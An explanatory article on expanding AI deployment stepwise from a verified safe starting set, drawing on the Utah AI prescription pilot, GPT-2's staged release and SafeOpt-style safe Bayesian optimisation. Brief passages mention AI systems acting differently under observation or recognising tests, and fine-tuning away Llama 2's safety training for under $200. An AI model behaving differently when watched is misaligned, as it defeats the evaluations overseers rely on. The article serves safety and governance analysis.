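# Expanding AI deployment outward from a verified safe starting set

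## What it means to widen deployment from a safe starting set

Widening deployment from a safe starting set means releasing an AI system first where there is good reason to think it safe, then extending it to more people, tasks or freedom of action as evidence comes in. A medical pilot that opened in Utah in October 2026 is a small example. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews each case afterwards. At a later stage, physicians mainly review a sample of cases. The company can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

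### The terms

Whether an AI system is safe usually depends on who is using it, what they are using it for, what the system can do, and the conditions of use. The same language model can be harmless when a student uses it to tidy an essay and dangerous when it holds the password to a hospital's records. The safe set is the collection of combinations of these factors for which there is adequate evidence that deployment is acceptably safe. A use that would do no harm is still outside the set until somebody has checked it. Some person or body also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, a choice that cannot be made from data alone.

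The starting set is the first safe set, which developers or regulators accept before any deployment evidence exists. The literature on the underlying algorithms calls it the seed. In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, the starting set is limited to topical treatments for adults whose acne is not severe, and a physician must approve each prescription, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes that boundary legally binding by barring the company, Nolla Health, from using its exemption for anything outside its written proposal. Without deployment data, the case for a starting set has to come from tests, an argument about how the system works, or existing knowledge of the domain. Nolla Health relied partly on domain knowledge,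 describing acne treatment as "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence".

An expansion step is one widening of the safe set along a named dimension, such as more users or more autonomy. The Utah pilot takes two steps at once when it drops the physicians' prior approval and raises the ceiling from 100 patients to 500. A gate is the decision to widen, hold or shrink the safe set, which the developer or regulator makes against criteria fixed in advance. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because a developer who sees the results first can nearly always interpret them as favouring release.

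Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, counted in sessions, prescriptions or miles. A clean record means little unless the exposure is known, because no serious adverse events in 100,000 prescriptions is much stronger evidence of safety than none in 100. A safety margin is the set of probably harmless uses that a developer blocks on purpose so that errors at the boundary do little damage. For example, a model might decline every question about growing dangerous viruses, including questions that any textbook answers. Contraction means removing part of the safe set after new evidence.

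The remaining terms describe how developers carry this out. Staged release makes a system available in stages. An access tier is a class of users who get a given set of abilities under given conditions. A capability unlock gives users an ability that the model already has but that safeguards had blocked, so the model need not change. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted people or organisations abilities withheld from the public. One release can involve all of these. For example, a laboratory might open a model to everyone in January with its hacking skills blocked, then unlock those skills in March for security firms it has vetted.

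### The dimensions along which deployment widens

Deployment widens most obviously when the number of users grows. The kind of user matters separately, because a thousand hospital pharmacists and a thousand anonymous account holders differ in skill, motive and how easily anyone can trace them. The volume of work the system does is also a separate dimension, since a single firm that builds a model into an automated process may generate more exposure overnight than many casual users do in a month.

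Abilities are what the system can do, such as writing code or searching the web, and domain is the field in which people use them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators sort AI systems into three access tiers. They make domain a separate axis because the worst case for the same ability differs by field.

Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person deciding each step. Toh and Jain grade it from 0 to 4:

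- At level 0 the system only responds to prompts.
- At level 1 it uses tools within a single turn, and a human confirms.
- At level 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints.
- At level 3 it works for extended periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world.
- At level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment.

The acne prescriber fits this scale badly. Once it prescribes without prior approval, it has real authority, but it can choose only from a short list of treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. The scale does not account for how much this limits the damage. Toh and Jain's rule for combining axes has a related weakness. They assign a system to the highest tier that any one axis indicates, which is cautious and easy to apply. But because each axis is considered separately, the rule could rate a system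 too low if its moderate biological skill and moderate autonomy are dangerous only together.

The last dimension is access to the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor how people use the model, block some requests or close an account. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and pass it on. Retraining can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Contraction along this dimension is close to impossible because a developer that stops publishing the weights still cannot recall the copies. Publishing weights also tends to widen deployment along the other dimensions, because the developer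 no longer controls who uses the model, for what, or how much.

How far a system spreads depends on more than the release decision. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate a model's availability from its accessibility, which depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the model is to a given person. Llama 3.1 405B was available for download, but they estimate that running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. This complicates staged deployment, because a compressed version that runs on cheaper machines, or a friendlier interface, can greatly change the number and kind of users without anyone approving a wider deployment.

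### Misuse and malfunction

People can cause harm by misusing the system, for example to write malicious code. The system can also cause harm when its user means well, by picking the wrong drug, deleting a database or, in the case that most concerns AI alignment researchers, working towards a goal that nobody gave it.

Ordinary use supplies good evidence about ordinary errors. If the next thousand patients resemble the first hundred, the error rate among the hundred helps predict the rate among the thousand. Ordinary use provides much weaker evidence about misuse, because attackers choose their inputs, learn from each other and may ignore a system until it is worth attacking. A few months without incident among friendly testers therefore reveal little about what would happen under open access. Better evidence comes from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, estimates of how much the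 system adds to what an attacker could already do, and knowledge of who the users are. It is less clear what ordinary use shows about misbehaviour by a capable system, which might act well under observation and differently elsewhere. In that case, an error rate from supervised use would be misleading.

Controls should reflect the relative risks of misuse and malfunction. Hardly anyone would use deception to get acne cream, so in Utah it makes sense to focus on checking prescriptions and do little to vet patients beyond confirming their identity. For a model that is very good at finding software flaws, vetting users is a reasonable main defence, but it doesn't prevent malfunction, and a carefully vetted hospital can still get a wrong answer. Greater autonomy makes both misuse and malfunction more serious.

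### GPT-2 and the origins of the idea

Staged release became a familiar term in AI through GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes four releases over nine months, each of a version with more parameters (weights) than the last.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
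|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

The main worry was misuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, describes the aim of the staged release as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The plan was partly improvised. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced the staging only in May, after it had released the smallest model.

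Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In an interim account in August, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. It also wrote that findings from a research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to publish the largest model, but it did not state how serious either would have to be to do so.

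In November, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on mixed evidence. On Cornell's ten-point credibility score, the largest version got 6.91, the next one down 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason for going ahead. This follows the logic of an expansion step, in which a developer compares what is already deployed with what comes next and proceeds if the difference is slight. Other findings weighed against release. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In August, OpenAI had written that a detector of synthetic text would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy to work. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, so GPT-2 would not have been released if OpenAI had made reliable detection a condition.

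OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model weights were public and nobody could measure how much the models were used. A programmer, Adam King, had meanwhile launched a website that let anyone try the released models, which brought in people who would never have run the code themselves.

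Other developers limited what the delay could achieve. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November language models larger than GPT-2 were public. OpenAI finished the staged release partly to give the field a worked example. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also adopted a staged release for its Grover model.

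GPT-2's staged release had two features that make expansion hard. Each stage released a different, larger model, so evidence about one had to carry over to the next, and the weights could not be recalled once released. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for avoiding this permanence through structured access, in which a developer offers controlled interaction with a model. This prevents harmful use, intended or not, and stops users from escaping the controls by modifying or reproducing the model. The argument is that weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

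Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information works poorly because users end up with either too little to run the system or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't run it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer that hosts the model can instead restrict particular uses and later revoke an ability that turns out to be harmful, which makes it practical to narrow deployment again. Critics object that this concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane answers that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them.

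Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed these options on a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, accessible to other software through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. As release becomes more open, outsiders can audit a system more easily but its developer has less control over it. Staged release fits the scale less neatly because it is more a way of moving between levels than a level itself. A leak can also cut a stage short. Solaiman reports that Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

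By 2026 access by vetted tier had become common practice for the strongest models.

### The procedure

Whatever the system, widening deployment from a safe starting set comes down to five steps:

1. Verify a starting set, using evidence that does not depend on deployment.
2. Choose an expansion step along a named dimension.
3. Set the gate, with its criteria and the exposure it requires, before any results arrive.
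4. Gather evidence on misuse and on malfunction inside the current safe set.
5. Widen, hold or shrink according to the gate, then return to step 2.

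## The algorithm behind the idea and what it assumes

Widening outward from a safe start has a mathematical counterpart in safe Bayesian optimisation, a branch of machine learning about improving a system by trial and error while trying only safe settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. In one of the paper's examples, physicians stimulate an injured spinal cord through implanted electrodes. They can choose from many stimulation patterns, some of which help the patient recover while others cause pain. Nobody knows in advance which patterns are painful, so the physicians begin with patterns similar to those they know to be safe and work outwards.

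Engineers mostly use the method to tune machines such as drones, so applying it to the release of AI systems is an analogy. The analogy is useful because a proof's assumptions must be explicit, so a developer can compare each one with their own deployment.

### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt works on a finite list of options, such as stimulation patterns. An unknown function f gives each option x a score, and the option is safe if its score is at least h, a threshold that people set beforehand. Testing an option returns its score plus random measurement error. The aim is to find the option with the highest score without testing an unsafe one. In AI deployment, an option would be one combination of users, uses, abilities and conditions, and its score would measure how safe that combination is.

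In the original version, a single score measures both benefit and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates the two, because a robot's controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot a physical limit. This version has several safety functions, and an option must meet the threshold on all of them. This suits AI systems better, since a model can make few errors in ordinary use and still be dangerous when a criminal uses it.

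The problem can't be solved without some prior knowledge. SafeOpt needs a starting set of options known to be safe and a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar options. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, L. If two options are a distance d apart, their safety scores differ by at most L times d. For example, if a road never rises or falls by more than 10 metres per kilometre, a driver 30 metres above the flood line knows that the next three kilometres are dry.

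SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to turn noisy tests into estimates. This statistical model begins with a wide range of possible curves for f and, after each test, gives more weight to the curves that pass near the measurements. For every option it produces a best guess and an uncertainty, which is small near tested options and grows further away. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the scores of neighbouring options are related.

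The confidence interval for an option x is the best guess plus or minus β times the uncertainty. It runs from l(x) to u(x). A larger β makes the intervals wider and the algorithm more cautious.

Each round then has five steps:

1. Update the confidence intervals with the latest test. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the earlier ones, so an interval can narrow but never widen.
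2. Work out the safe set. An option x belongs to it if some safe point z, normally one that the algorithm has tested, satisfies l(z) − L·|x − z| ≥ h, where |x − z| is the distance between them.
3. Find the expanders, which are the safe options where a good result could enlarge the safe set. An option z is an expander if u(z) − L·|x − z| ≥ h for at least one x outside the set.
4. Find the safe options that might be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
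5. Among the options from steps 3 and 4, test the one with the widest confidence interval.

SafeOpt uses a lower bound on the function's value to decide which points are safe to test, and an upper bound to decide which of those points are worth testing. If the upper bound is too high, the algorithm wastes a test, but a lower bound that is too high can cause harm because the algorithm may test an unsafe point.

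The algorithm in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) chooses the safe test expected to be most informative about whether some other point is safe, rather than testing wherever uncertainty is greatest. It starts at the boundary of the safe set but sometimes goes back to test inside it. Similarly, a developer might learn more about the next stage of deployment by studying existing users carefully than by testing a handful of cases at the edge.

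### A worked example

Suppose the options lie on a line, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each step widens deployment a little. The threshold h is 0, L is 0.5 per step, and the starting set contains only point 0.

| Test at | Lower bound from the test | Lowest possible scores further out | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 at point 1, 0.2 at point 2, −0.3 at point 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 at point 3, −0.3 at point 4 | 3 |
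| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 at point 4 | none |

The first test shows that the score at point 0 is at least 1.2. The score can fall by at most 0.5 per step, so it is at least 0.2 at point 2, and points 1 and 2 both join the safe set. The score at point 3 could be as low as −0.3, so point 3 is not added yet. The test at point 2 then gives a lower bound of 0.7 there, which means the score at point 3 is at least 0.2. This is enough to add point 3 but not point 4.

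More tests at point 3 would help only if the score there might be 0.5 or higher. If the score's upper bound is 0.4, and the upper bounds at the earlier points are also too low to reach point 4, no expanders remain. Expansion then stops even if point 4 is safe, because SafeOpt cannot establish that it is.

A test can certify points up to a distance of (l − h)/L away. At point 0 this is 1.2/0.5, or 2.4 steps, which rounds down to two. Passing a test by a wider margin therefore justifies expanding further.

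Now suppose that L is really 1.0. The score at point 2 could then have been as low as 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, so the test at point 0 justified going to point 1 but not to point 2. Adding point 3 was also a mistake, since its score could have been as low as 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3.

In this example, point 2 turned out to be safe, with a score of at least 0.7, so nobody would have noticed the error. A series of expansions that went well therefore does not show that L was right.

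### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee concerns the ε-reachable region. To define it, suppose we could measure the score of every safe option to within an error of ε. We start with the starting set and add each option x for which some z already in the set satisfies f(z) − ε − L·|x − z| ≥ h, repeating until no new option qualifies.

Sui and colleagues assume that:

- every option in the starting set is safe;
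- L is a correct limit on how fast f changes;
- the complexity of f is below a known bound B;
- the measurement errors are bounded and average out to zero;
- β follows a formula that uses B.

SafeOpt has two proven guarantees, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. Every option it tests during the run is safe, and after a finite number of tests it identifies an option whose score is within ε of the best in the ε-reachable region. Along the way, the safe set grows until it covers that region. The proof's bound on the number of tests increases with the size of the region and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

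The theorem's guarantee covers only what is reachable from the starting set. No algorithm could do better with the same information, because knowing f only to within ε is not enough to establish that anything further out is safe.

The probability δ covers only the risk from unlucky measurements. If a user sets δ to 0.01, the chance of even one unsafe test is at most 1%, provided that L, B and the other assumptions are right. The theorem puts no limit on the chance of harm if they are wrong.

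The safe set in SafeOpt also never shrinks, because the confidence intervals only narrow. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, there is never a reason to withdraw anything. A deployment's assumptions may fail, so it needs a way to shrink its safe set, which SafeOpt does not provide.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing data, including ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. They counted a recommendation as safe if the viewer's rating was at least the average of all ratings. For one viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer had rated above that threshold. An ordinary optimiser with no safety rule made *So I Married an Axe Murderer* its fourth recommendation, and that film's rating was below the threshold.

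Sui and colleagues also used data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, and SafeOpt safely explored much of the reachable region. These results are encouraging evidence of SafeOpt's efficiency, but weaker evidence of its safety when its assumptions are wrong. In further simulations, they drew the unknown functions from the same kind of Gaussian process that SafeOpt assumes.

### StageOpt and SafeMDP

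SafeOpt mixes enlarging the safe set with searching it for the best option. StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), separates the two. It first tests only expanders, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the remaining uncertainty about them is small. It then looks for the most useful option within the safe set.

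The separation helps when safety and benefit need different measurements. In a clinical trial, physicians could use the first stage to ask patients only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and measure its effect on recovery later. In experiments with patients with spinal cord injuries, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

In deployment, StageOpt resembles a pilot run only to gather evidence about safety, so the pilot's users may get little benefit while it lasts. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) point out in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that the proofs for SafeOpt and StageOpt concern where the search ends up and do not limit the total benefit lost on the way. They prove such a limit for their own two-phase algorithm, whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

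SafeOpt and StageOpt can also jump to any safe option at will. A robot exploring a landscape cannot, because it has to travel through the places in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this in an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of a system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. SafeMDP enters a new state only if it meets three conditions:

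- **Safety:** the score of the state is above the threshold, by the same rule as in SafeOpt.
- **Reachability:** an action leads to the state from one that is already in the safe set.
- **Returnability:** a path leads back to the earlier safe set through safe states alone.

It is not enough for a location itself to be safe. A rover could stand on the flat floor of a crater without tipping over, but it might have to cross a dangerous slope to get in, or be unable to climb out. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores every state that is safe, can be reached safely and allows a safe return, without getting stuck. They assume that the number of states is finite and that the result of every action is known beforehand. They demonstrated the method on digital models of terrain.

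Returnability is a useful condition for deployment because a developer has to check it before taking a step. Hosting a model usually satisfies it, but publishing the weights does not. It can also be lost unintentionally. If a hospital adopts an AI system and lets go of the staff who used to do the work, the developer can still switch the system off, but the hospital can no longer safely go back.

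Reachability matters because every intermediate stage has to be acceptable in its own right. A plan that ends with a well-supervised national service is unacceptable if thousands of people would use the system for a year before anyone hired the supervisors.

### Unknown constants

The main criticism of SafeOpt is that people who use it rarely know the numbers on which its guarantee depends. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, identify two problems. The first is β. In the original formula,

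β² = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the current round and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about f. The factor of 300 can make the intervals so wide that exploration never gets going, so engineers have usually replaced the formula with a small constant.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, took shortcuts when they first applied SafeOpt to a real drone. They set β to 2, dropped L, and counted a setting as safe whenever its own lower bound cleared the threshold. They found good settings without a failure. But according to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of used a shortcut of this kind, and the shortcut voids the safety guarantee.

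The other problem is B, the bound on the complexity of f. Its technical name is a bound on the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and it measures roughly how much and how sharply the curve wiggles. Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive it from the kind of knowledge that engineers have. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function in each of three settings:

| Setting | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
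|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula for β, correct complexity | 0 |
| Valid formula for β, complexity set too low | 1,338 |

The last two settings used δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. The theory therefore worked well with correct inputs but failed badly when one was wrong.

A single simulated function is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. In a broader test with 100 functions and β fixed at 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole true curve in about 27% of data sets, and the rate varied widely between functions. The measurements came from only a quarter of the range that Fiedler and colleagues checked. That makes the test severe, but a developer expanding from a starting set also extrapolates from a small tested area.

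Fiedler and colleagues argue that adjusting β until the failures stop defeats the purpose, since the tuning runs would themselves include unsafe tests. They raise the same objection to estimating L from data, because the tests that supply the data already have to be safe. Choosing a very cautious value of B may leave the algorithm stuck, and hardly anyone has enough intuition about B to know what a cautious value would be.

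OpenAI faced a version of this difficulty when it drew conclusions from how little GPT-2's credibility score had risen at the last step. Small increases over past steps are reassuring about the next step only if there is some independent reason to expect the increases to stay small.

### Replies to the criticism

Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler rule, in an algorithm called LoSBO. It relies on L and on E, the largest possible measurement error. If a test at z gives a reading of y, then x is safe if

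y − E − L·|x − z| ≥ h.

In the worked example, a reading of 1.4 with an error of at most 0.2 would give the same lower bound of 1.2. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next test, but a mistake in that model now slows the search without endangering safety. If L and E are right, every test is certain to be safe. In exchange, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable region, although it explored well in simulations.

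This leaves the problem of finding L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, and says that practitioners have to judge case by case whether it can be trusted. That seems reasonable for a car's steering, where engineers know how quickly the forces can change, but no comparable physics describes how people will use a chatbot.

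Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, agree that assuming a known bound on complexity is "highly unrealistic", and estimate one from the measurements instead. Their algorithm generates many random curves that fit the data so far, calculates the complexity of each, and takes a value near the top of the range as the bound. It also uses this estimate in place of L.

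Tokmak and colleagues prove that their version remains safe with high probability, and they tested it on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. The proof assumes that the true function's complexity behaves like a random draw from the same distribution as the complexities of the generated curves. This may be easier to accept than a guessed number, but it is still an assumption about an unknown function.

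Later papers continue in this direction. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers more kinds of measurement error and criticises the practice of fixing β. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) develops new confidence bounds for a SafeOpt-style algorithm but, like the rest of this work, still assumes a non-empty starting set known to be safe. Better statistics can reduce the dependence on L and B, but they do not provide the first safe point.

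*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes expansion as a loop. A more accurate model of the system enlarges the zone where it can operate safely, and data from the larger zone make the model more accurate. The paper proves that the zone and the model both improve steadily until they reach equilibrium. In experiments on standard control tasks, this took only a few rounds, with no safety violations. On this account, an expansion that stops may simply have reached the limit of what safe evidence can support.

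Practice has changed less than theory. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that most applications still fix β at a value such as 2 or 3, and that this may produce usefully cautious behaviour. It lists successful uses on drones, legged robots and other machines, as well as a case in which wrong settings for the Gaussian process led to safety violations. These results support SafeOpt as a careful way to explore, but its guarantee seldom applies to the versions that engineers run.

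### Safe regions that do not connect

Even with every constant known, SafeOpt cannot cross a gap of unsafe points to reach other safe points. Suppose that in the worked example points 6 to 9 are safe and much more useful than points 0 to 3, but points 4 and 5 are unsafe. SafeOpt would never find points 6 to 9 from point 0, and it might never find point 0 if it started from point 7. The choice of starting set therefore limits what the process can achieve.

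Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way across for robots. SafeOpt treats each test as a sealed box, in which the user picks a setting and then sees the result. An engineer can watch a robot during the test, however, and step in before it fails. GoSafe makes use of this in three stages:

1. It expands the set of safe control settings from the robot's usual starting position, as SafeOpt does.
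2. It varies the starting position too, in order to learn from which states a backup controller can rescue the robot.
3. It tries settings from anywhere, including possibly unsafe ones, and switches to the backup controller if the robot comes to the edge of the states from which rescue is possible.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, GoSafe returns to the first two stages to explore it. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, GoSafe finds the best safe setting overall and, with high probability, avoids failures. They demonstrate it on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm balances a rod.

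The method depends on noticing danger early and on having a backup that works from that point. The first stage of Utah's acne pilot has both. A physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so the state can learn how the system prescribes before trusting it to prescribe alone. The approach works less well for a model that answers dangerous questions, because the harm may be irreversible once somebody reads the answer.

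Data from a similar system can also help the algorithm cross a gap between safe regions. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune mobile phone antennas, a task in which testing one setting can take a day. Before the search begins, their algorithm finds the most similar antenna with existing data and adds ten of that antenna's data points to the model. In one simulated example, the added data let the algorithm reach three separate safe regions.

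The algorithm's weak point is how it chooses which antenna to borrow data from. It assumes that antennas that are similar on one setting, beam width, are also similar on another, tilt. This held in the simulations, but Castell Blasco and Bouton note that a poor match reduces the benefit. The borrowed data also feed into the safety estimate, so a poor match could presumably make an unsafe setting look safe. Regulators take a similar risk when they rely on results from another country, as do developers when they rely on results from an earlier model.

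### The assumptions in deployment

SafeOpt's rule needs a distance between options, and deployment has no natural unit of distance. The change from 100 acne patients to 500 is numerical, but it is much less clear how far acne cream is from antibiotics, or a chatbot that suggests code from one that runs it. A developer that calls the move from suggesting code to running it "one step" is in effect making a claim about the Lipschitz constant L.

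Deployment also tends to produce less informative evidence. A test in SafeOpt measures how far an option is above the threshold, and this margin determines how far to go next. A month without incidents usually shows only that nothing went visibly wrong. In the worked example, a lower bound of 1.2 justifies two further steps and a lower bound of 0.2 justifies none, but in deployment both could look like a month without incidents.

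The table sets out what each assumption would mean for the release of an AI system.

| Assumption | What the algorithms need | What it means in deployment | Does it plausibly hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | Every point in the starting set scores at least h | The first users and uses are acceptably safe before any deployment evidence exists | Often, if the start is narrow and people check the output. It is harder to show for a general-purpose model with countless uses. |
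| Smoothness | Scores change by at most L per unit of distance, and L is known | A small widening changes the risk by a small, predictable amount | Plausible when adding more users of the same kind. Doubtful for new abilities or greater autonomy, where L is anyone's guess. |
| Calibrated uncertainty | The true score lies within the intervals as often as the theory requires | The developer knows how wrong its safety estimates could be | Partly, for common errors that people can count. Poorly, for rare or unfamiliar harms. |
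| Prompt and visible feedback | Each test returns a measurement before the next choice | Harm comes to light, and reaches whoever decides, before the next gate | Plausible for side effects that patients notice and report. Doubtful for secret misuse and slow harms. |
| Reversibility | SafeOpt can go back to any earlier point, and SafeMDP requires a safe path back | The developer can withdraw access, and users can manage without the system | Usually, for hosted models, unless users have come to depend on them. Not for published weights. |
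| A world that does not fight back | The function f stays the same while the algorithm explores | Neither users nor the system change their behaviour in response to the safeguards or the stage of release | Reasonable for ordinary errors. False for users who search for weak points, and uncertain for a system that might behave differently under observation. |

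## Choosing and checking the starting set

SafeOpt takes its first safe points as given. A developer or regulator has to argue that a starting set is safe, and can appeal to six grounds: the system is too weak to do the harm, it adds little to what people can already get, a person checks every output, the users are few and vetted, a comparable system has a clean record, or someone has mathematically proved a property of the system. Most real starting sets rely on more than one of these.

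### Systems too weak to do the harm

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harm in question, whoever uses it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how to build one for cyberattacks:

1. List the risk models, meaning the ways in which somebody could use the system to cause harm.
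2. Derive proxy tasks from them, which are tests that stand in for the real attack.
3. Define the settings in which to run those tests.
4. Connect the results to the claim that the system cannot do the harm.

A sound inability argument can support a wide starting set because it does not rely on safeguards or on users' good character. However, it covers only the harms the developer thought of, and one success at the real task refutes it. Half-hearted testing can also make a system look weaker than it is. AISI tested AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own using tools, and found that raising the usual cap on computing changes how capable they appear and how hard a task they can solve. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the strongest models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a failed test may not show inability.

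Developers also need to define "too weak". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how AI companies used to report that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for releasing these models now depends on safeguards working. Anthropic made this change for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed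 the threshold. That seems right, because a developer should not assume that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it cannot show this.

### Systems that add little

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new system and the risk in a baseline situation. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add little risk. This was part of OpenAI's reasoning when it published the largest GPT-2 model. The argument shows only that the world is about as dangerous with the system as without it, not that the system is safe.

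Everything depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four that AI developers could use:

- human performance on the same task;
- the state of the world at an earlier date, such as 2023;
- the company's own previous model;
- a competitor's model.

At least six companies reportedly consider competitors' models in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allows it to relax safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

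European transport regulators use a similar comparison, known by the French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so a less safe competitor does not lower the standard. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

A company that compares its model with a competitor's has to know how capable the other model is and how good its safeguards are, but it often lacks this information. Even if the company judges both correctly, deploying its own model may raise the total risk. Accidents tend to increase with the number of users, so a second model that gives bad medical advice harms additional people. Criminals can also combine two models with different strengths.

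Small increases also accumulate. If each release is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, fifteen releases can more than double the risk even though each one passes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world that has modern AI or one without it.

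A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, objects that a developer can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month add 10% between them. It also suggests that with three developers, each would carry about a third of the total risk. A commenter corrected this with an example. Suppose that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, that the first to succeed decides the outcome, and that its system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, compared with about 86% for two developers, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The correction is right, but it strengthens the case against using marginal risk to justify release, because the third developer would pass a marginal test in a situation that nobody should accept.

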